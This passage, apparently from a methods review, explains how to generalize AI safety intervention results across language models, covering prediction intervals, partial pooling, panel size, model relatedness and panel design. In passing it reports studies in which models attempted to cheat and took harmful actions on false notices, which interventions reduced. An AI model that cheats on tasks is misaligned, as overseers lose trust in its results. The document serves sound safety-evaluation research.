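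The problem is even worse with three studies. Friede and colleagues analysed three small studies of a drug given after liver transplants in children, measuring the effect as a log odds ratio. The upper limit for τ was 0.94 with a half-normal prior of scale 0.5, 1.65 with a scale of 1, and 3.37 with a uniform prior from 0 to 4. With a τ of 0.94, the odds ratio in most settings would be within a factor of about 6 of the typical one. With a τ of 3.37, that factor would be over 700, which is hard to believe of any ordinary treatment, so a prior meant to be neutral can amount to an extreme assumption.

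Friede and colleagues recommend scales of 0.5 and 1 for log odds ratios, partly because evidence from earlier medical meta-analyses supports them. AI researchers have less evidence of this kind. They could base a prior on how much the effects of similar interventions have varied across models, but effects in percentage points depend on how often each model misbehaves without the intervention, so a scale that suits one test may be far too wide or too narrow for another. A scale for log odds ratios is somewhat easier to reuse across tests.

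Higgins and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian approach naturally allows for full uncertainty, especially in prediction, but is sensitive to prior judgements. Noma and Schwarzer warn that Bayesian prediction intervals may not reach their stated success rate in small meta-analyses. The simplest check is to compare the Bayesian interval with the confidence-distribution interval. In the five-model example, the confidence-distribution interval of about 0 to 20 is close to the Bayesian one with a scale of 10, so a researcher who prefers a scale of 2.5 is relying heavily on prior opinion and needs a good argument for it.

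A prediction interval can also be hard to use, because most decisions depend on whether the benefit is large enough. *Random effects meta-analysis* lists the probability that a treatment will be effective in a future setting as another option. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* proposes reporting the expected proportion of comparable studies with a worthwhile benefit or harm. Suppose a safety prompt is worth using if it lowers harmful answers by at least 5 points. If the mean reduction is 10 points, nearly all models would see a reduction of at least 5 if τ were 0.7, but only 84% would if τ were 5, and 68% if it were 11. The proportion is easier to understand than τ but just as uncertain, so it should also be reported with an interval.

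### Random slopes and partial pooling

Researchers who keep the individual answers can also build the random-effects model into the logistic regression that tests for differences between models. As before, *p* is the probability of a harmful answer and *x* is 1 with the safety prompt, but each model's effect is now a draw from a distribution:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j + b_j\,x \qquad\qquad b_j \sim N(\mu,\tau^2)$$

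Statisticians call $b_j$, the prompt's effect in model *j*, a random slope. A common mistake is to let only the intercepts, $a_j$, vary. The analysis then allows some models to be more harmful than others but forces the prompt to have the same effect in all of them. The standard error for that effect will usually be too small for a claim about other models, and adding more requests will shrink it further.

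*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) uses random slopes to study why language models perform worse in some languages. One possible cause is that a model breaks words in some languages into many small pieces. The paper tests seven models with downloadable weights on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. It lets the effect of this splitting on accuracy vary by model, with half-normal priors on the amounts of variation. A study of a safety prompt could use the same structure, replacing the number of pieces with the presence or absence of the prompt.

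In their results, 46.3% of the variation in scores on reasoning tasks came from particular combinations of model and benchmark, more than came from overall differences between models. If safety tests behave similarly, a prompt could work well in one model on one set of requests and poorly on another set. A study that pools several sets of requests should therefore include a term that lets the prompt's effect vary across combinations of model and request set. Otherwise, a quirk of one test may look like a property of the model.

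Random slopes also produce a second estimate for every model in the panel. The analysis pulls each model's own result towards the average, and pulls harder when the result is noisy or the models seem alike. This is partial pooling. In the simple case it is a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta_i = B\,y_i + (1-B)\,\hat\mu \qquad\qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}$$

In the five-model example, D's own estimate is a fall of 4 points. If τ is 5, *B* is 0.61 and the pooled estimate for D is a fall of 6.3 points. If τ is 0.7, *B* is 0.03 and the pooled estimate is 9.8, close to the average. Partial pooling reduces the typical error across the panel because the most extreme results are usually partly luck. It would be a reasonable way to guess how well the prompt works in D if nobody could test D again.

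In safety work, partial pooling can hide a failure. If model D really resists the prompt, pooling pulls its estimate toward the others, most strongly when the panel is small and the estimate of τ happens to be near zero. Researchers should publish the separate estimates as well as the pooled ones, and retest any model whose own result suggests that the intervention failed or caused harm.

Pooling also works badly when the effects fall into separate groups. Kanaan and colleagues tested a warning against false notices, which lowered harmful actions by 20 to 22 points in three models and by 2 to 4 points in the other two. A bell curve fitted to these effects would peak near 14 points, making that the most likely effect in a sixth model, even though none of the five models had an effect close to it.

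### Whether the tested models are a sample of anything

All of these predictions treat the panel as a sample, but researchers don't choose language models at random. They test models that they can afford, that their software supports or that reviewers expect to see. The population is also hard to define, since it may include models that do not exist yet. On this view, μ and τ describe an imaginary population, so a prediction interval calculated from them has no real-world meaning.

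Random-effects models can, however, rely on exchangeability instead of random sampling. Exchangeability means that before seeing the results, researchers have no reason to expect a larger effect in one AI model than in another, tested or untested. Formally, swapping the AI models' names would leave the joint probability of their effects unchanged. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if this holds for an unlimited series of quantities, they behave like independent draws from some unknown distribution. Friede and colleagues accordingly describe the effects in their statistical model as "random (or exchangeable)". Medical researchers are in a similar position because they don't sample clinical trials at random either.

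Exchangeability is still an assumption, and it is false for the class of all language models. A prompt is unlikely to affect a tiny model that barely follows instructions in the same way as it affects the best commercial systems. The assumption is more believable when researchers state a class, such as chat models released in 2026 that reliably follow system prompts, and explain how they chose models from it. Wind and colleagues, for instance, included only models with public weights, so their panel could support predictions about other such models but gives no direct evidence about commercial systems whose weights are secret. If researchers expect effects to depend on something measurable, such as model size, they can include it in the analysis and assume exchangeability only among models of similar size.

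Some panels violate the exchangeability assumption in ways that researchers can easily check. The clearest case is a panel that includes a model on which they developed the intervention. If they wrote the safety prompt by trial and error on model A, they had reason to expect it to work there, so A is not exchangeable with the rest. Leaving A out lowers the average only from 10 to 9.5 points, but it widens the standard prediction interval from about [4, 16] to about [−4, 23]. Related models cause a different problem, because several versions from one developer may provide little more information than one.

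If exchangeability holds but the bell curve is doubtful, researchers can still make a weaker prediction. Suppose they measure a sixth model as precisely as the first five. Its estimate is equally likely to have any rank among the six, so it has a two in six chance of being the lowest or highest. The range of the five-model example, 4 to 15 points, is therefore about a 67% prediction interval for the next measured effect, whatever the shape of the distribution. A large panel allows a much stronger prediction. In the radiology study, a short explanation written by a doctor who knew the correct answer reduced dangerous overconfidence in all 34 models. A 35th model exchangeable with them would have only a 1 in 35 chance of improving less than all of them.

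If exchangeability fails, no formula can make the prediction valid, because there is no basis for inferring the effect in an untested model from the effects in the tested ones. The average over the panel and the estimate for each tested model remain valid. Anyone who wants to use the prompt on another model then has to test it there or show that whatever makes the prompt work is also present in that model.

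## How many models a general claim needs

The number of models researchers need to test depends on the claim. To say that a safety prompt works in five named models, they only have to test those five. To say that it works in more than 95% of some class of models, they have to sample at least 59 models from the class and find a benefit in every one. The calculations below treat the tested models as independent. Related models provide less information, so a panel with several models from one family has to be larger.

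### Claims about the tested models

In the five-model example, harmful answers fell significantly in models A, B, C and E but not in D. A partial conjunction test, which Benjamini and Heller introduced in 2008, can check whether these results justify saying that the prompt works in at least four of the five. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) applies the test to language software compared on many datasets, and the same method works for an intervention tested on many models.

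Researchers start with a one-sided p-value for each of the *k* models. This is the probability of an estimated fall at least as large as the observed one if the prompt did not reduce harm. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest. To test whether the prompt works in at least *u* models, they take the *u*th smallest and multiply it:

$$p^{u/k} = (k-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

| Claim: harm falls in at least | p-value used | Multiplier | Adjusted p-value |
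|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 models | 0.0001 (C) | 5 | 0.0004 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.0013 (A) | 4 | 0.005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0062 (E) | 3 | 0.019 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.012 (B) | 2 | 0.024 |
| All 5 | 0.16 (D) | 1 | 0.16 |

The data support "at least four of five" but not "all five". The multiplier doubles the fourth-smallest p-value to allow for chance. If the prompt worked in only three models, that p-value could be small only if at least one of the other two models had a small p-value by chance, and either of them could. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) notes that a claim about all the models needs no multiplier, but the largest p-value must itself be below the threshold.

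Egami and Hartman use this test to check whether the direction of an effect generalizes. They recommend reporting the adjusted p-value for every threshold, and these p-values need no further correction. They also extend the test to targets outside the experiment, but this requires assuming that the target's effect lies between the smallest and largest effects tested. If that is true and the prompt helps every tested model, it must help the target too.

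Counting the significant results also gives four here, but it overstates the number in larger panels. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets on which two programs performed equally well. The count included at least one false difference in 96% of simulations, compared with 0.1% for the formula above. They also reanalysed a comparison of two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages. The difference was significant in 11 languages when each was tested separately, but the formula gave only 6.

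A more powerful version, based on Fisher's method of combining p-values, supported a difference in 16 languages because it also uses results that are not individually significant. But it requires independent results, and it overstated the count 23% of the time when the simulated datasets were correlated. Experiments that send every model the same requests usually produce correlated results, so the simpler formula is safer for them.

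The more models a study tests, the harder it is to show that an intervention works in all of them. If the prompt truly lowered harmful answers by 10 points in every model, and each estimate had a standard error of 4, the benefit would be significant in all five models in only about 34% of experiments. With 20 models, it would be significant in all of them in about 1% of experiments. An 80% chance of significance in every model would take about 420 requests per arm with five models and 570 with 20.

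### Claims about most models

A claim about most models of a kind needs a sample from that kind. Suppose the prompt fails to help in a share *f* of the target population. A randomly chosen model then benefits with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independently chosen models all benefit with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. If all *k* do benefit, researchers can rule out any *f* that would make this outcome less than 5% likely. The 95% upper bound on the share of failures is therefore

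$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

This is 45% for 5 models, 26% for 10, 14% for 20 and 5% for 59. For larger panels, 3/*k* is a good approximation.

So five successes in five models are just enough to support a claim about "most models", if "most" means more than half. The next table gives the smallest panel needed for stronger claims and for cases where the intervention fails in some models.

| Claim: the intervention works in | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
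|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of models | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| More than 75% | 11 | 18 | 23 |
| More than 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| More than 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The severe instruction that Kouremetis and colleagues tested reduced attempted cheating in 19 of 22 models. Taken at face value, three failures in 22 give an upper bound of 32% on the failure rate, so the instruction would work in more than two thirds of comparable models. But the individual results are noisy, so some of the 19 reductions could be due to chance.

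Such noise weakens the conclusion. If researchers count every estimated fall in harm as a success, a model on which the prompt has no effect will still count as a success half the time. The upper bound then doubles, to 90% for five models, 52% for ten and 28% for twenty. Counting only statistically significant falls lowers the bounds to 47%, 27% and 15%, but some models that do benefit would then count as failures, and every failure raises the bound. In the five-model example, counting D as a failure gives an upper bound of about 66%, so this method does not support a claim about most models, even though the average benefit is clear.

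A general claim needs fewer models if the target population is small. Suppose a company can choose among 30 models, tests a random 20 of them, and finds a real benefit in every one. If three of the 30 did not benefit, the chance of missing all three would be only 3%. The company can therefore conclude that at most two of the 30, or 7%, fail. For a very large population, 20 successes would give a limit of 14%. Defining the target population precisely can greatly reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion becomes outdated as developers release new models.

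### What one failure can refute

A single model that does not benefit refutes the claim that an intervention works in all models of a kind. For example, when Chen and colleagues restricted the options of AI agents, the restriction clearly helped three of the six models, but Mistral and Gemma became worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. This refutes the claim that the restriction helps agents in general. Researchers cannot prove such a claim without testing every model of that kind, since even after 59 successes, the intervention could still fail in 5% of models.

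The failure has to be real, though, and model D's result is too imprecise to establish one. Larger panels also produce more apparent failures by chance. If the true fall were 10 points in each of 20 models, with standard errors of 4 points, there would be a 12% chance that at least one model showed no fall. Researchers who single out the worst result should multiply its p-value by the number of models tested, or retest that model with fresh requests, which often takes less work than it sounds because only one model needs more data.

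One counterexample refutes a universal claim, so researchers can look for models on which they expect the intervention to fail. A few well-chosen tests can refute the claim faster than a large random sample. These tests do not show how common failures are, so a claim about most models still needs a random sample.

### Claims about spread and prediction

Claims about how much the effect varies need more models than claims about its average. Even if researchers measured every effect perfectly, a small panel would give only a rough estimate of τ. For effects that follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for τ comes from multiplying the estimate by

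$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the denominators are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. The table gives these factors, along with the multiplier in the standard prediction interval for one further model. The last column shows how far that interval extends on either side of the average if the estimate of τ is 5 points.

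| Models | Interval for τ: multiply by | Prediction multiplier | Half-width of prediction interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 12.7 | 73 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 3.2 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 2.3 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 2.1 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 2.0 | 10 |

Three models are almost useless for prediction. Going from three to ten narrows the prediction interval a great deal, but going from ten to fifty narrows it only slightly and mainly makes the estimate of τ more precise.

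The number of models needed to predict a benefit depends heavily on τ. Suppose the average fall is 10 points and the estimates are exactly right. The prediction interval would exclude zero with six models if τ were 3, nine if τ were 4, and almost 90 if τ were 5. If τ were 6, no number of models would be enough, because more than 2.5% of models would have a true effect below zero.

With two models, the confidence interval for τ runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate, and the standard prediction interval cannot be calculated because there are no degrees of freedom left. Testing an intervention on a second model is like repeating an experiment once, and Hedges and Schauer (2019) argue in *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication* that a single repeat does not settle whether a result replicates.

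Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program…*, rightly avoids generalizing from two models. Panossian tested whether two versions of GPT would turn a psychological theory into more similar programs when the theory was written as labelled instructions instead of ordinary prose. Panossian collected 320 programs but randomized the format in 16 blocks, and therefore treats the sample size as 16. In a plan fixed before the data existed, Panossian described the two versions as "fixed comparison cases" and ruled out inference to future models. After the results, Panossian writes again, "Two model snapshots is two, and no model-general conclusion is drawn."

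Only 19 of the 108 preregistered criteria were met, so the results did not support the hypothesis. Panossian applies the same limit to this negative result and does not claim that the format has no effect in other models. Researchers who find that an intervention fails in two models should be equally careful.

### More models or more prompts

Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between testing more models and sending more requests to each one. If the goal is to estimate the average effect in a population of models, the variance of that estimate is

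$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\tau^2 + s^2}{k}$$

where *s* is the standard error of each per-model effect. More requests reduce only *s*², but more models reduce the whole expression.

| Design, if τ = 5 | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Five models, standard error 4 | (25 + 16)/5 = 8.2 |
| Five models, twice as many requests each | (25 + 8)/5 = 6.6 |
| Ten models, original number of requests each | (25 + 16)/10 = 4.1 |
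| Five models, unlimited requests | 25/5 = 5.0 |

Doubling the number of models is better than sending unlimited requests to the original five. Doubling the requests to those five would help as much only if τ were zero.

This comparison assumes that a new model costs nothing beyond its requests. In practice, researchers may have to get access to it, adapt their software or retrain it. Let *v* be the variance that one request per arm would give, so that $s^2 = v/n$ with *n* requests per arm. If adding a model costs $c_m$ and sending one request in each arm costs $c_r$, the total cost is $k(c_m + c_r n)$. Minimizing the variance for a fixed total gives

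$$n^* = \frac{\sqrt{v}}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c_m}{c_r}}$$

Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many patients to recruit at each hospital. In the five-model example, *v* is about 3,700 squared percentage points, which gives the following numbers.

| Cost of adding a model, in pairs of requests | Best number per arm if τ = 5 | Best number per arm if τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 100 |
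| 100 | 120 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 960 |

A study gains more from spending on requests than on models when it has fewer than $n^*$ requests per arm. The five-model example has about 230 per arm, so with a τ of 5, more requests would be the better choice only if adding a model cost more than about 360 pairs of requests. Adding a model probably costs much less than this for a system prompt that researchers can test through an ordinary interface, but it could easily cost far more for a training method that they must apply to each model separately.

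The best design for estimating the average effect can be poor for supporting other claims. If the work of adding a model were equivalent to only 10 pairs of requests, the resources for the five-model example would cover about 25 models with 40 requests per arm each. The variance of the estimated average would fall from 8.2 to about 4.9, but each model's own effect would have a standard error of almost 10 points, so researchers could say very little about which models benefited.

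More requests are also more useful than a sixth model when the claim concerns only the tested models, or when one model's result is unclear, because testing a sixth model would not measure the prompt's effect in the other five. If the prompt's true effect in D is a 4-point fall, about 1,500 requests per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test.

To use the formula, researchers need a guess at τ before the main study, and results for similar interventions can help. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* gave 12 models ten versions of a prompt asking for uses of a plastic bottle, with 100 answers to each. Prompt effects common to all models accounted for 36% of the variation in the originality of the ideas, and model-specific prompt effects for another 12%. The standard deviation of the model-specific effects was therefore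 about 0.6 times that of the common effects. For the number of ideas, the model-specific effects were larger than the common ones, accounting for about 11% of the variation compared with 4%. Creative tasks are not safety tests, but these results suggest that τ could quite plausibly be half as large as the average effect.

### Repeats, wordings and judges

Researchers also have to decide how often to repeat each request. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the best allocation for its own estimates of how models' responses are distributed. With *T* responses in total and *M* responses to each prompt, the variance is

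$$\frac{M\,V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}{T}$$

where the two terms in the numerator are the variation between prompts and the variation between responses to the same prompt. It is smallest when *M* is 1, so researchers should send as many different prompts as possible, once each. If the two kinds of variation were equal, collecting five responses per prompt would triple the variance compared with collecting one response to each of five times as many prompts. The calculation assumes that new prompts are free, which is not true of expert-written tests for dangerous behaviour.

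In the simulated grading study from *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, repeating the same request also helped least. A single grade had a reliability of 0.74, and five repeats raised it only to 0.78. Four grades from two models, each using two wordings of the instructions, raised it to 0.88, while four wordings with a single model raised it to 0.84. A claim about a type of safety prompt, rather than one exact text, likewise needs tests with several wordings of that prompt.

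AI judges can be an even larger source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analysed 141 answers from a safety benchmark and found that differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%. If the same judge scores every model in a panel, testing more models does not average out that judge's mistakes either.

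The best allocation differs between tests, so the paper recommends a small pilot study to find the main source of variation. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, most of the variation came from the questions, and repeating them was largely a waste of money.

### Estimating the size of a study from a pilot

The formulas above suit effects expressed as a single number. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) offers a method for other kinds of results, such as a ranking of several interventions. It defines a study's external validity as the probability that two independent replications of the same size would give sufficiently similar results.

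To measure similarity, researchers choose a kernel, a function that scores how alike two results are in the respects that matter. A kernel can compare whole rankings or check only whether the same option comes first. Researchers use these scores to calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of results, and set a tolerance ε for it.

Matteucci and Neumann prove that this distance shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of experimental conditions. Researchers can therefore run a small pilot, resample its results to imitate pairs of replications, and find the distance *q* that 95% of pairs with *n* conditions each stay below. The number of conditions needed is then about

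$$n^* \approx n\left(\frac{q}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

For instance, if replications with 10 conditions differ by up to twice the tolerance, the study needs about 40 conditions. The researchers simulated this procedure using existing results on ways of preparing data for a classifier. They added datasets ten at a time and stopped at 20, when they estimated that 13 were needed. The estimates from 30 and 40 datasets were both 12.

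In their example with language models, Matteucci and Neumann estimate how many subtasks are needed to compare 45 models reliably, not how many models to test. They use published benchmark results, keep the models fixed and resample the subtasks. To plan a study of safety interventions, researchers would have to do the reverse, comparing a fixed set of interventions and resampling the models. The resulting estimate would still apply only to models like those in the pilot, since Matteucci and Neumann warn that their estimates concern the pool of conditions studied.

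Agreement between replications can also be uninformative. On some of the benchmark's tasks, most models failed nearly every subtask, so they tied in the rankings and replications agreed almost perfectly at any size. The same would happen in a safety test so easy that no model gave harmful answers with or without the intervention. The method would then indicate that a very small panel was enough, even though the test provided no evidence about whether the intervention works.

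## How varied the models must be

Finding a benefit in all 59 models tested supports a claim about more than 95% of a population only if the 59 are independent, and language models often aren't. Developers release one model in several sizes, fine-tune each other's open models and train on overlapping data. An intervention that works in one model is probably more likely to work in related models, so testing a related model usually adds less information than testing an unrelated one.

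### What a related model adds

Suppose researchers test *F* families with *m* models in each. The true effect in a model differs from the population average partly because of its family and partly for reasons of its own. Let ρ (rho) be the share of the variance τ² that comes from families. It is also the correlation between the effects in two models from the same family. Leaving measurement noise aside, the variance of the average effect is

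$$\frac{\rho\tau^2}{F} + \frac{(1-\rho)\tau^2}{Fm} = \frac{\tau^2}{Fm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent models would give τ²/*Fm*. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which survey statisticians use when a poll interviews several people in each household. Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective number of models.

If twelve models come from three families of four, and effects are correlated 0.7 within families, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1. The twelve models are then equivalent to 12/3.1, or about 3.9, independent models. The table shows how this number changes when the twelve models are divided among more or fewer families.

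| Panel of twelve | Effective number if ρ = 0.3 | Effective number if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One family of 12 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Three families of 4 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Four families of 3 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Six families of 2 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| Twelve unrelated models | 12 | 12 |

Adding models from the same families helps only up to a point. With three families and a ρ of 0.7, the effective number of models never exceeds 3/0.7, or about 4.3, even with hundreds of models. Adding a single model from a fourth family to the original twelve would raise it to about 4.9, if researchers weight the families appropriately.

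Panels drawn mostly from one family are worse. Ten models from one family and one from each of two others provide only about as much information as 1.9 independent models if researchers average all twelve effects directly. Averaging within each family first and then across families raises this to 3.3.

Treating related models as independent makes results look more precise than they are. If τ is 5 points and each per-model effect has a standard error of 4, the average over twelve independent models has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the twelve models come from three families of four, with a ρ of 0.7, the standard error is 2.8. Relatedness also weakens claims about most models. Twelve successes in twelve independent models would put an upper limit of 22% on the failure rate, but if the twelve provide about as much information as four independent models, the limit is very roughly 53%.

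The right value of ρ depends on the target population. Someone who wants to know whether a prompt works in Qwen models should test many Qwen models, and in that case their common ancestry is not a drawback.

### Evidence that models resemble each other

Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, calculated an effective number for five small models. They asked each model whether each of some 65,000 Linux software packages was related to cryptography, and took a majority vote. If the models had voted independently, each with the same chance of saying yes to any package, the number of yes votes per package would have had a variance of 0.378. The actual variance was 1.17, which gives a design effect of 3.1 and an effective number of about 1.6. The implied correlation between models is 0.52, at which even an unlimited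 number of models would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

This calculation probably overstates how dependent the models are, because it treats agreement on correct answers as a sign of dependence. Five perfect classifiers would agree on every package, so the formula would count them as one classifier.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of how similar models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also shared more mistakes,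 even when their developers and architectures differed. A panel of the best model from each leading company may therefore be less varied than it looks.

Researchers have used the overlap in AI judges' errors to estimate how many independent votes a panel provides. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-written product labels, used 21 combinations of judge and prompt. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so the 21 combinations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided only about two independent votes, even though they came from seven families.

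Developers' names are an imperfect guide to how closely models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a direct connection. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that counting providers or families does little to predict whether models will fail together. They measured diversity from the replies that 38 models from 20 providers gave to open-ended prompts. Their method compresses two models' replies together and separately, because similar texts compress better together. It then removes the part of the result that length and the mix of characters would explain.

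Pairs of models that differed more on this measure were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association held after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. A researcher could use this measure to screen candidates for a panel, since it needs only the models' ordinary output.

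The 38 models form 703 pairs, and each model appears in 37 of them. Tieman and Markou therefore resampled models rather than pairs to calculate confidence intervals. Anyone who compares models pairwise needs the same precaution.

### Tests of common descent

Researchers can test directly whether models with public weights share ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that relies on a model's hidden units having no natural order. Training starts from random numbers, so similar units in two separately trained models share positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned model largely keeps its parent's arrangement. The test matches the most similar units in two models and checks whether their positions agree more often than chance would predict. Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models, it correctly identified all 69 related pairs, even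 though one of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text) after starting from its parent's weights.

*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) calculates a distance between models from their weights, even when they differ in size and in how they divide text into tokens. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters takes about 17 hours and costs $30, not counting downloads. Ritch found several models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, whose listed parent may be wrong. The method can still miss a distant relative. It placed Llama-3.2-1B about as far from Llama-3.1-8B as an unrelated model would be, although developers had made the 1B model by cutting down the 8B model and then training it extensively on a larger model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues used a second test, for models of different shapes, to identify the layers that the 1B model had inherited.

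Both methods define relatedness narrowly. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random numbers, even if they trained on the same data or one learned to imitate the other. Ritch likewise warns that the distance alone cannot detect imitation. If a developer trained two models separately but gave both the same safety training, the models could pass both tests of independence, yet they might well respond to a safety prompt in the same way.

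### Whether relatives respond alike

The ρ in the design effect depends on whether an intervention that works unusually well in one model also works unusually well in its relatives. Researchers have seldom measured this, and none of the measures above captures it. Shared weights show only that one model descends from another, and shared errors show only that two models give similar answers. For example, two models can give the same harmful answers without a safety prompt but different answers with it.

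To estimate this correlation, researchers would need to test several interventions on several models from each family. They would also have to separate similarity across all models from the additional similarity within families, because only the latter reduces the effective number of models. If a prompt lowers harmful answers by 10 points in every model, its effects are no more similar within families than between them, so testing many models from the same family doesn't weaken the evidence.

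In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) tested whether ordinary prompt wording affects different models in the same way. The study put combinations of 100 adjectives into the instructions for five models and estimated how much each adjective changed their accuracy on MMLU. When the adjectives were ranked by the size of their effect, the rankings for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini, had a correlation of 0.44. Correlations between models from different families were close to zero, such as 0.12 for Phi-3 and Llama-3-70B and −0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3. On a second benchmark, two Llama models of different sizes had a correlation of only 0.18.

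The related models o3 and GPT-4o mini tended to be sensitive to the same words, but not always in the same direction. "Academic" was among the most helpful adjectives for o3 and the most harmful one for GPT-4o mini, so an intervention built on that word could help one model and hurt the other, even within the same family.

The near-zero correlations between families are also hard to interpret. Malmqvist compared each model's ranking on the first benchmark with its ranking on the second, and the correlation was again about zero for both models tested. The lack of correlation between families may therefore reflect noise or the choice of questions as much as any difference in ancestry.

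In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that negotiate a budget on behalf of simulated people. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how closely the group's final budget matched what the person it represented wanted. In nearly 6,000 discussions among agents from five developers, agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state preferences as numbers. The researchers then ran 6,000 more discussions using only Gemini models, and the same instructions again had significant effects. The five Gemini models differed in average influence by at most 1.28 percentage points, which was less than the range across models from different developers.

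The instructions' average effects appeared in both panels, which is encouraging. But the 1.28-point range measures how much the models' overall influence varied, not how much their responses to an instruction varied. Five models could have the same average influence and still each respond differently to "be less cooperative".

Some evidence from safety interventions suggests a low ρ. Kouremetis and colleagues could not predict from a model's family how it would respond to an instruction against cheating, and the warning that Kanaan and colleagues tested worked well in one Gemma-2 model but barely worked in another. A ρ of 0.7 may be much too high for prompts like these. That value is more plausible for a steering vector or a retraining method applied to several fine-tuned versions of one base model, though this too is a guess. Until someone measures ρ for the relevant kind of intervention,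 researchers can report the effective number for both a low and a high value of ρ, as in the table above.

### Composing a panel

Models might respond differently to an intervention for reasons other than family. Before choosing which models to test, researchers can list the properties that could plausibly change its effect, then select models that vary in those properties.

| Property | Why it might change the effect |
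|---|---|
| Developer | A developer's models often share data and safety training |
| Base model | Fine-tuned versions inherit much of its behaviour |
| Size | Small models may follow instructions less reliably |
| Architecture | Steering vectors act on internal parts that differ between designs |
| Post-training | This stage teaches a model when to refuse and whose instructions to follow |
| Reasoning mode | A model that reasons before answering may reconsider the instruction |
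| Release date | Newer models may have seen the published prompt or test in training |
| Baseline safety | A model that rarely misbehaves has little room to improve |

Eight properties with two levels each make 256 combinations, far more than anyone will test, but researchers don't need them all. Some statistical designs balance up to eleven two-level properties with only twelve cases, so that for any two properties, each of the four combinations occurs three times. Real models rarely fit such a design exactly, because nobody makes a large version of every architecture, but it is a useful target. The main thing to avoid is a panel in which two properties always occur together. If all the reasoning models are also the largest ones, a weak effect in them could be due to reasoning or to size.

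Baseline safety has more than one dimension. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study by independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models. They used statistical methods from educational testing, which estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Three dimensions accounted for 77% of the variation between models:

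- **Refusal strictness:** how readily a model refuses. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones that merely looked harmful.
- **Truthfulness:** mainly whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods. It was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm:** a dimension that the researchers inferred from two benchmarks, one of them about health. It had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

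A single safety score would hide these differences. A strict model that repeats falsehoods and a permissive one that doesn't could have the same average score, but a prompt that encourages refusals would probably affect them differently. A panel for testing such a prompt should therefore include strict and permissive models, with both truthful and untruthful ones of each kind.

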